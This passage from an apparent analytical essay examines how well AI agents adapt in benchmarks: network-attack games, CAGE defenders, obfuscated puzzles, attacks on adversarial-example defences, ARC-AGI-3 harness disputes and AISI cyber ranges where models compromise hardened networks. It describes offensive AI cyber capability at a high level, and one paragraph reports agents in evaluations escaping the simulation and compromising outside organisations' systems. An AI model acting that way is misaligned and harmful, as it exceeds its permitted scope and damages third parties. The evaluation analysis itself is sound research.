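ReAct had no generalisation gap to close either, because it had not trained on the five familiar layouts and the sixth was no newer to it than the others. Its weights stayed fixed and it kept nothing from one game to the next. Within a game, its prompt listed its last ten actions and their outcomes, which gave it some chance to learn from feedback. Running it again without that list would show how much the feedback mattered. Of its 13 losses, 12 came when it ran out of permitted invalid actions, so most of its losses came from not learning from rejected moves.

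LLM-BERT used the same language model as ReAct to analyse the situation, but smaller models trained on records of ReAct's games chose its actions. Its win rate was little more than half of ReAct's, which shows how much results depend on the harness. It won almost as often with new addresses as with familiar ones (51.6% and 52.2%), but its wins took 29 steps on the new layout and 13 on the familiar one.

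That difference in steps may have little to do with familiarity. The familiar score came from one layout, which was also easy for ReAct. It needed about 9 useful actions per win there, and 14 to 19 on the other four training layouts. The layouts evidently weren't equally hard for ReAct, though they should have been if they differed only in their addresses. Only one layout was held back for the test, so some of the 95% may be due to chance in which layout that was.

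None of these games had an active defender. NetSecGame offers defenders an action that blocks an address, but the researchers did not enable it. The firewall allowed the same connections throughout, so an agent that had worked out a route in one layout could follow the equivalent route in every other.

### Defenders in altered networks

Defending programs can be just as brittle. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train six defenders for the second CAGE Challenge, a public competition to protect a simulated company network. A defender loses points while an attacker controls machines and each time the defender resets a machine to a clean state, so a perfect score is zero. The best of the six, which chose each action by a vote among 37 trained models, scored −57 and came second in the competition.

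The researchers then altered the network, in one version by swapping the names and operating systems of two servers. This only relabelled the network, but the best defender's losses tripled, to a score of −172. Its input was a fixed list of bits, each describing one property of one named computer, so it had learned what to do about particular names. It had probably also learned which decoy services to place on which server, and decoys only work on the right operating system. Swapping four staff computers in the same way, which also changed the order in which an attacker finds machines, brought the score to −166.

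Adding new routes from staff computers to servers lowered the score only to −71, a much smaller drop than new labels caused, even though the routes changed the network's structure. How much a change affects an agent depends on how the agent represents its surroundings, so a designer can't judge the effect by looking at the network.

Wolk and colleagues also checked the difficulty of the three altered networks. A defender that did nothing and another that followed a simple rule both scored within a few percent of their original results on all three, so the changes had not made the networks much harder to defend. Such a check should be standard. It also gives a baseline for judging the trained defenders' losses. The simple rule scored −824 on the original network, and the best of the trained defenders did far better than that even at its worst. But the ranking of the trained defenders changed.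 A single tuned model that had ranked fifth of six on the original network came first, with −95, when the staff computers' names changed.

The researchers also changed the attacker. The original never attacked a machine it had already taken, while the new one picked targets at random and so wasted turns on machines it already held. The new attacker was weaker, since a defender that did nothing lost 794 points to it, compared with 972 to the original. Yet five of the six trained defenders did worse against the new attacker, by between 11% and 65%. Unfamiliar tests are usually harder too, but this one was easier, so unfamiliarity better explains the lower scores. The drops were small in absolute terms, at about seven points for the best defenders. None of these programs could update itself during the test, so the experiments show how much performance suffers without adaptation but not how to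 make agents adapt.

### Puzzles with the same solution and different code

Honarvar and Coppock found with their rewritten puzzles that language models are much less sensitive to names. Their tool turned each of 16 puzzles into 24 versions and ran the known solution on every version to confirm that it still worked. Each combination of model and settings tried every version five times.

The models solved 98.0% of the original puzzles and 97.3% of those with new names throughout. Adding misleading comments (97.0%), useless conditions (95.1%) or useless functions (94.3%) made little difference, but useless loops lowered the rate to 88.5%. The rate on the original puzzles was high partly because the researchers kept only puzzles that earlier models could solve reliably.

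When the tool made all four insertions in the same program, the rate fell by 34 points to 64.0%, even though this version limited each type of insertion to keep the program from growing too long. Testing the insertions one at a time and adding up the losses would have predicted a drop of only about 17 points.

A commercial-style disguise lowered the solve rate more, to 28.4%. The researchers applied it with an outside program that encrypts the text inside a puzzle's code and compresses the whole file. The 28.4% overstates how well the agents handled the disguise, because in three of the 16 puzzles the agent only has to run the file it receives, and no disguise makes that harder. If the agents always solved those three, they solved about 12% of the other 13.

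The agents rarely gave wrong answers. In 97.9% of failures they used up the 200,000 tokens allowed per run. On puzzles with the combined changes they made nearly twice as many tool calls, many of them searches for the relevant lines. In two runs on the same compressed puzzle, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised the compression and wrote a program to reverse it. In one run the program worked and the model solved the puzzle. In the other the program had a syntax error, and the model tried several poor alternatives before fixing it, which left too few tokens to finish.

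Both runs involve feedback from the environment, but the puzzle's trick never changed. The solve rates measure how much extra work an agent can do on a fixed budget at least as much as they measure its understanding. A larger budget might turn many of the failures into successes.

### Many defences, simplified and real

These puzzle families change the surface of a task but not its solution, whereas *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) keeps the goal the same and varies the defences of image classifiers. It contains 75 implementations of defences against adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. Some defences train the classifier on such images, while others try to detect and reject them, or to clean every image before classifying it. The agent receives the code of a defended classifier, 1,000 images and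 a limit on how far it may alter them. It succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

The benchmark contains 24 implementations that Google had rewritten for a self-study course, to make them as easy to analyse as possible, and 51 that are real research code. To find the real code, the team started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed these to 211 with suitable defences and public code, and managed to run the code of 46. The real set therefore leaves out the code that was hardest to use.

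| | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025). The project's public table of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are useful for comparing the two kinds of code but not for judging what agents can do today. The 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also uncertain, because the earlier version of the paper gives its successes as 6 of 51 in one place and 9 in another.

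Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 performed about equally on the simplified defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the simplified set and better on the real one. Results from the simplified set alone would therefore have misled anyone choosing a model or judging its danger.

Much of the difference between simplified and real code comes from trouble working with the code, so the real defences were not necessarily stronger. Carlini and colleagues divided the attack into four steps to see where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed. It failed on 40 real defences, half of them at the first step, which was only to run the defended classifier in a form that an attack could use. It failed on nine more while making the classifier differentiable, which it needed to do to calculate which changes to an image would have the most effect.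 The comparison is also imperfect, because the defences in the two sets don't correspond one to one, and models may have seen more of a public course than of obscure research code.

A worse failure to adapt involved old software. Sixteen of the defences used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no model broke any of them. In the logs, models called functions that did not exist in that version and spent most of the run on such errors. They kept relying on their existing knowledge even though each error was evidence that it did not apply.

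The successes depended partly on human guidance. General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, and scores rose only after the team supplied the four steps, which follow how a human expert works. Some of the defences already had published attacks, but prior exposure to these seems less likely to have helped, since giving a model the attack paper did not significantly improve its results. A stronger model might make better use of the paper, so the check would need repeating for later scores.

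### Why a renamed network is not an unfamiliar defence

Changing one factor can show whether an agent depended on it, if the difficulty stays the same. But an agent can pass such a test without learning anything, as the conceptual agent would have with perfect rules.

Renaming is an especially weak test of adaptation because the agent can look up the new addresses and then follow its old plan, whereas a new defence makes the plan itself fail. We therefore can't tell from ReAct's 95% how it would respond if the firewall closed the connection it was using.

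NetSecGame could support that experiment because each scenario's settings include its firewall rules. An evaluator could keep the addresses, close the usual connection and open a less obvious one. Running the simple baselines in both versions, as Wolk and colleagues did, would show whether the new rule had merely made the game harder. Comparing agents with and without their record of failed attempts would then show whether feedback helped them find the other route. A further round should change the addresses and the firewall together, since the puzzle families suggest that an agent may cope with each change separately but fail when they are combined.

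## Unfamiliar games that agents must learn by playing

An agent that has never encountered a particular firewall rule has still read a great deal about firewalls. A game designer can remove this advantage by inventing rules that no manual describes. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and revised in April, does this with 135 small video games.

### A game without instructions

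An agent playing *ARC-AGI-3* sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. It learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so it has to find out what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning. Nothing on the grid changes while the agent thinks, because the foundation wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

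Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough that players can learn the controls by trying them, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The foundation tolerates some luck on the first level. In one game, random play wins it once in 355 tries, far more often than the general limit of once in 10,000. The foundation required that a million random moves fail to beat the later levels, so an agent that completes them has almost certainly learned how the game works or started with a good idea of it.

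Twenty-five of the games are public, with 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026), which tests its own agent on all of them. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the foundation keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. To show that such scores prove little, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### The human baseline and the score

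The foundation had ten members of the public try each game once, without instructions, and kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. This is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. If that is roughly right, Alberto is wrong to claim in the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%.

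To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and picks the one in the middle (the slower of the middle two if the number is even). If that person took h actions and the agent took a, the agent's score for the level is

(h ÷ a)²

A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. An agent that beats the human earns a small bonus, which can raise its score for the level to at most 115% according to the paper's text, or 132% according to its printed formula. The game's score is a weighted average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a bonus on early levels can't make up for missing later ones. The final score is the average over all games.

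Suppose the human baseline for the third level of a five-level game is 20 actions, and the agent takes 50. Its efficiency is 20/50, or 0.4, and its score for the level is 0.4², or 16%. The weights of the five levels add up to 15, so the third level is worth 3/15 of the game, or 20 points out of 100, and the agent gets 3.2 of them. If it had still been playing after 100 actions, five times the baseline, the foundation would have stopped it to save money.

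Squaring the ratio penalises brute force. In a 2025 preview competition, the top two entries tried as many actions as possible in the hope of finding a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%.

The formula also makes scores harder to interpret. An agent that completes all five levels with twice as many actions as people scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first two levels but never completes a third scores 20%. Their scores are only five points apart, even though just the first agent has worked out the whole game.

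The comparison with people also gets stricter as a game goes on. Each level's baseline includes only people who completed that level, so those who gave up earlier no longer count. A falling score on later levels may therefore reflect a stronger human baseline as well as weaker play by the agent.

### The rise in scores

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original rules compared agents with the second-best of the ten players and gave no bonus for beating that person. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% under those rules. Under the April revision, which uses an easier baseline, it scores 0.50%, the highest of the launch scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. An easier baseline can't lower a score, so the foundation must have changed something else too.

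The next models barely improved on this. Alberto reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

Scores can jump like this because agents tend to work out a game either completely or not at all. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules. Each newly understood game can therefore add a lot to the total at once. The foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even in games it could solve, and this is true of brute-force methods, according to the report.

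### Two harnesses on the same day

ARC Prize published two headline scores for Astra at the same time, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were for the same private games, but with different harnesses.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next, but it has to decide what to write down. When OpenAI examined the official harness in July, it found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see its recent moves and brief notes on them, but without its earlier reasoning it had to interpret the game again each time.

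The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's maker designed for that model. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings that control how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
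| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster, presumably because it didn't have to keep working out the same things.

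The bottom row doesn't fit this explanation so well. If the "none" setting really switches private reasoning off, the adapter has no reasoning to preserve, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must account for the gap of over 60 points. Oddly, Astra also did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps. Running each memory feature separately would help to settle this.

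OpenAI had argued for such features in July, after its own experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI argues that its models are trained and sold with these settings, so a test without them measures the harness as much as the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol's score comes from the public games, which are easier than the private ones Opus 5 played, so the comparison doesn't show that Sol was better.

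In ARC Prize's view, the Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with its maker's own tools. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Chollet made a similar distinction in reply to OpenAI's July result. The Decoder reports that he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

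TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that news coverage, including its own, should not have compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two scores came from different harnesses. But its headline goes too far, because the model and the harness both matter a great deal. Sol had retained reasoning and compaction in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3% on easier games, while Astra had much the same features and scored close to 100% on harder ones. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

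The adapter's score seems more relevant to measuring adaptation than the Standard score. An agent can only learn from feedback if it keeps what it learned, and someone who uses Astra on an unfamiliar system will probably leave its memory features on. The Standard score measures only how well a model learns when it has to take its own notes. It is still the better figure for comparing models from different companies, provided the models had the same features. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the interface.

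### Better adaptation or training on similar games?

As with simulated networks, a model trained on thousands of similar games may not need to adapt to a new one, even if that game is private. The foundation tries to keep the effects of such training off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the companies' data.

There is some evidence that Opus 5 had such training. Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and has not explained its gain on the benchmark. ARC Prize, however, attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Guanghan Ning also tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. It scored 43.4, a statistical tie with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

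Two of Ning's puzzles are more informative than the totals. In one built around common game mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them from feedback. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor. Ning says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. Two puzzles are also a small sample, and a model that had read widely about games could guess common rules from the opening picture.

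Astra's record is harder to interpret. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This could be because it learns more from each move or because it starts out expecting the right kind of rule. People also bring expectations from other games, so the comparison with them doesn't show which explanation is right.

ARC Prize also ran Astra with a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This looks much more like learning from feedback, since Astra extended its programs as it saw more of the game. But this is only one example, and the human testers had no such tools.

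The foundation already estimates the fewest actions that a player who knew the rules from the start would need in each of its games. Human players use more than this on a first attempt, and the foundation attributes the extra actions to exploring and learning. ARC Prize compares Astra with the median human player rather than with this minimum. If Astra's first-level action counts were consistently close to the minimum across games, it could have done little exploring, and prior exposure to similar games would be the more likely explanation. If Astra clearly exceeded the minimum on the first level but came closer to it on later levels, that would suggest learning.

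A more decisive test would use pairs of games that look alike, one with the usual rules for such games and the other with one rule reversed. Human testers would confirm that the reversed game is no harder. An agent that relies on training with similar games should do well on the first game but keep following the usual rule in the second, while an agent that adapts should recover after a few wrong moves. Researchers could tell which happened from the logs. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a method for reading such logs, in which coding agents compare a model's reasoning with a written solution to each game.

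### Playing the same games again

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent plays a game the first time it encounters it. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an open-source project in which agents play the same games several times, which shows whether they improve with practice. The agents write manuals on the games, which agents in later runs can read. Bedi published the results for Agno, a company that makes software for building agents, so they come from a vendor's own experiment.

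GPT-5.6 Sol played the 25 public games in one run without manuals and three runs with them.

| Run | Score | Levels completed (of 183) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without manuals | 96.15 | 180 | 9,422 |
| With manuals, first | 100.00 | 183 | 7,891 |
| With manuals, second | 94.81 | 179 | 7,601 |
| With manuals, third | 100.00 | 183 | 7,189 |

The scores don't improve steadily. They start too close to the maximum to rise much, and the second run with manuals scored lower than the run without. The number of actions is more informative, since it fell with each run and ended 24% lower. Part of the drop in the second run with manuals may come from the four levels it didn't complete, but the first and third runs with manuals completed every level, and the third took 9% fewer actions than the first.

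Fewer actions don't necessarily mean the agent understood the games better. The games are deterministic and each run repeats the same levels, so a manual could just list the winning moves. Testing the manuals on new levels with the same rules would reveal this, because an explanation of the rules would still help there but a list of moves would not. Several runs without manuals would also show how much the action count varies by chance.

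Agno's agent first scored 96.15, before it had any manuals. With the same model on the same games, OpenAI got 38.3% using its preferred settings, and the official harness gave 13.3%. Agno's harness, whose builders could study the public games, must therefore have contributed a great deal to that first score.

Bedi is more interested in what happened when other models read Sol's manuals. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.78 on its first run with them and 96.42 on its second. But he reports no run of Gemini without the manuals, so we don't know how much they helped. If they did help, then one agent can explore an environment and pass what it learned to a cheaper one.

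### What the games leave out

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have a narrow format, with fixed mechanics and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. They lack opponents that react, which is the most important omission for judging how an agent would cope with a defended network. Some games contain guards, but these follow rules, so an agent that has worked out a guard's patrol can rely on it for the rest of the level. A human guard who noticed an intruder would change the route.

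Failed exploration also does little lasting harm in these games. An agent can undo a move in some games and restart a level in all of them. A restart affects only the current level and counts as one action, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). Wasted moves lower the score but don't make the game harder. In a company network, a careless attempt can raise an alarm or crash a machine the agent needed, and no command restores the earlier state. An agent that has learned to try everything in the games could do the same in a network, where it would be a serious mistake.

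The games also give clearer signs of progress than a network gives an intruder. The agent always knows which level it is on, so it finds out at once when it has done something right. An intruder might find a password and not learn for hours whether it is useful.

Finally, every game has a solution, and at least two untrained people have found it within half an hour. A stuck agent can assume it has missed something and keep looking. In a well-protected network there may be nothing to find, so the agent has to judge from its failures whether to continue.

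## Hardened networks with no planted route

AISI's early cyber ranges, like the ARC-AGI-3 games, always had a solution, so an agent that got stuck had missed something. The designers of The Last Ones, a simulated company network, planted a 32-step route to the goal. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the route, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

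A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in reliability. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the run, an agent would need to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of runs, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. With ten attempts per version, the gap between the two checkpoints could also be chance. Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system, provides better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

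AISI described The Last Ones as "weakly defended", so few defences kept an agent from the planted route. Finishing the range shows that an agent can find clues and carry out a long plan. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, tests what an agent does when the designers have tried to block every way in, which The Last Ones could not show.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company.

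The network has several fixed defences. Its corporate, management and research parts each have their own Active Directory forest. Active Directory is the Microsoft software that stores a company's accounts and controls who may log in to what. A forest is a self-contained installation of it, so an intruder who controls one forest doesn't automatically control the others. According to Help Net Security, the company also uses single sign-on and endpoint protection, administrators have a dedicated workstation for privileged work, and machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them, which makes it harder for an intruder to read or alter.

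An agent starts on its own machine, with a connection to the network but no login details. Its only objective is to recover the password hash of the built-in administrator account in the research domain. AISI told the agents nothing else. A hash is a scrambled version of a password that Windows stores instead of the password itself. Evaluators can check the hash by comparison, as they would a flag in a puzzle, but the designers didn't have to plant it because every Windows domain has a built-in administrator account.

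Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the agents also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a method during a run. They are unlikely to have memorised a walkthrough, because the network was new and its designers had no solution to publish. Recall is therefore a much weaker explanation for success here than on public puzzles. General skill remains a strong explanation, since any large model has been trained on a great deal of text about Windows networks.

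The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on cyber defence, helped review the security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* repeats another outlet's claim that the NCSC found no complete route to the goal. If that is right, the agents found a route that expert reviewers had missed, though reviewing a design is different from attacking the finished network for many hours.

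SpecterOps has a commercial tie to OpenAI, the developer of the models that AISI tested. SpecterOps (2026) announced on 5 November that it had joined OpenAI's partner network to bring OpenAI's security tools to its own customers. Diario TI dates AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra to 10–13 November. Nothing suggests that the partnership affected the range or that OpenAI learned about its design, but a builder without such a tie would be better for the next version.

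### The runs

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

Mathur reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short another run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost $10 to $11 an hour (median cost divided by median time), so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

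Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time but doesn't give the number of attempts. A model with a one-in-four chance of success per run would fail all of three runs 42% of the time, but all of twelve only 3% of the time. If AISI ran Sol just a few times, the older model may be able to solve the range occasionally.

AISI's announcement gives Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models, though AISI expects to test other companies' models in future. The results therefore don't support the claim in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. Mathur credits Zero Energy with stronger security controls but also mistakenly calls it "a small, weakly defended company network", which is AISI's description of The Last Ones.

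AISI's evidence for adaptation comes from how the agents worked. According to the technical report that Help Net Security quotes, they tested hypotheses, built or repaired tools, and combined what they had learned on different systems. Their work drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography. AISI had not seen comparable behaviour in its earlier ranges.

This is better evidence than a completion rate, because the fixed rule of identify, look up and exploit should rarely be enough in a network whose designers tried to remove known weaknesses. Repairing a tool also requires noticing how it failed. But this is a description of selected behaviour and doesn't measure how much of the success depended on that behaviour. A run of 73 million tokens could include many blind retries alongside the experiments. AISI would learn more by restarting runs from a saved state,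 with and without the result of a key experiment.

### Conditions that favoured the agents

AISI had meant the agents to start outside the company and break into its external machines first. A fault in the range's router let them pass off their connections as internal ones. They could therefore reach protected services straight away, including the servers that control the company's accounts, though they still had no passwords. Mathur quotes AISI as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", the usual term for a test that assumes the initial break-in has already happened. According to Diario TI, AISI's review of the range had missed the fault.

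The runs therefore show what the models could do from inside the network's outer boundary. Engadget wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra "broke in on the first try", which is more than the runs show. If Sol had the same access, the fault alone can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol didn't. But it may still be an important part of the explanation if the Astra models noticed what the router allowed and Sol never did.

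Once inside, the agents faced automated endpoint protection but no security team. A blocked attempt in Zero Energy therefore gave information only to the attacker, which could take as long as it liked to work out what had happened. In a watched network, the attempt could also have alerted the defenders. The fastest run would have given a real team more than five hours to notice something, and the median GPT-6 Astra run nearly two days. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

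AISI also turned off a set of Windows protections that use virtualisation to isolate sensitive parts of the system. One of them, Credential Guard, protects login secrets from an intruder who has taken over a machine. The protections didn't work well in the range, whose Windows machines were themselves virtual. Intruders often use secrets from one machine to get into another, so Credential Guard might have closed some routes or made them slower. AISI could test this by running the Windows machines on physical hardware, which would avoid the technical problem.

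The software updates dated from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Some routes may have used flaws that a current update would have fixed. The old updates make the network less hardened but no less realistic, since many companies install updates late.

It is less clear whether the network's size and contents made the attack easier or harder. The network was small, which left less to explore. It was also fully on-premises, with no cloud identity providers. AISI acknowledges that this is unusual, since most organisations rely on those providers and on cloud-based security tools. Taking over Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that an agent could deal with such services. But the range also had no real users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems that build up in a real company, and Haigh thinks it may be more secure than many live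 networks.

The results are also limited as evidence about harm. The goal was narrow, and an attacker who wanted to steal research or stop a business from operating would still have work to do after reaching it. AISI disabled the safeguards against cyberattacks that OpenAI puts on its public models, so the runs measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

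### When an unintended route counts

In a range with a planted route, an unintended shortcut is normally a defect. If a designer's mistake let an agent skip twenty of the steps in The Last Ones, the agent would reach the goal without doing most of what the range was meant to test. That standard can't apply to Zero Energy, because its designers intended no route and all 23 successes would be disqualified.

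A better question is whether the flaw belongs to the simulated company or to the test equipment. Real companies misconfigure routers, and finding such mistakes is part of an intruder's job, but a bug in the program that checks the submitted hash would exist only because somebody was running a test. In the Hugging Face incident, the clearest case of agents leaving the simulation, agents running cyber evaluations compromised other organisations' systems, as *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* recounts. Those agents also found an unplanned route, but it doesn't show how they would have fared against the network they were supposed to attack, and it harmed outsiders. Zero Energy ran with the internet off, which gave its agents much less opportunity to do the same.

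By this standard the router fault belongs to the simulated company, and the successes that used it should count. But the fault also removed the first stage of the attack, so those successes aren't evidence of breaking in from outside. AISI seems right to have kept the successes, disclosed the fault and described the actual starting position.

Whether using the fault was adaptation depends on how each agent found it. An agent that checks for this sort of mistake on every network is applying a general skill. An agent that first tried the external machines, failed, and worked out from the responses that the router would accept something else was learning from feedback. Both could make the same successful connection, so only the record of what came before it would distinguish them.

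Failures are harder to interpret when a range has no planted route. A planted route guarantees that the range has a solution, so a failure must be the agent's. Until a model first solved Zero Energy, AISI had no such guarantee, and a failed run might have meant only that the network was secure. A planted route also makes partial progress easier to measure. AISI could plot how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones each model completed, but a range without planned steps has no such list to count from. If a report says only that Sol failed, readers can't tell how far it got.

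It would also help to know how many routes the 23 successful runs took. AISI writes of "attack paths" in the plural. If nearly all the runs took the same route, one fix to the network could bring the success rate down to zero, at least until the agents found another, whereas a single fix would hardly matter if the runs took many routes.

According to Mathur, AISI plans to make such a correction by strengthening the network's isolation, and to test agents from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. If AISI first repaired only the router and reran the same two models, it would close one route while keeping the goal and the rest of the network the same, which renaming addresses can't do. A model that had relied on the fault would then have to find another way in.

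### What counts as hardened

In September, Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI and found no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". In an apparent contradiction, AISI then reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every run it completed.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
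| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The closest comparison to Zero Energy is FrontierCyber, which also has no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34. Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened". It may mean the Elite challenges, none of which either model solved, but the tiers are based on Irregular's predictions and are a poor guide to difficulty. Astra did better on Hard than on Medium, and Sol's success rate rose slightly with each tier until Elite. AISI's predictions were no better, since it had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget.

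One of Irregular's examples of incomplete protection involves a common browser. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the content sandbox, a barrier that confines such code. Irregular notes that a complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a second flaw to get past the sandbox. By that standard, Zero Energy with Credential Guard off wasn't fully hardened either. But AISI calls a network hardened if it combines many sound protections, even if one or two are missing.

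Another of Irregular's examples is good evidence of learning through experiment, though it covers only one product. Astra found a way for a mobile app to change text messages that the app only had permission to read. Astra first studied the relevant parts of the system, then tested its idea on its own message databases, and changed the target message only after the method had worked there.

OpenAI's own evaluation seems to contradict Irregular more directly. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* describes expert testers running the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and on the operating system it gained full control starting from an ordinary user's rights. The results may differ because the testers chose easier targets than Irregular's, gave the model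 more help, or used "hardened" for something Irregular would call ordinary. A list of which protections were on in each test would resolve much of this uncertainty.

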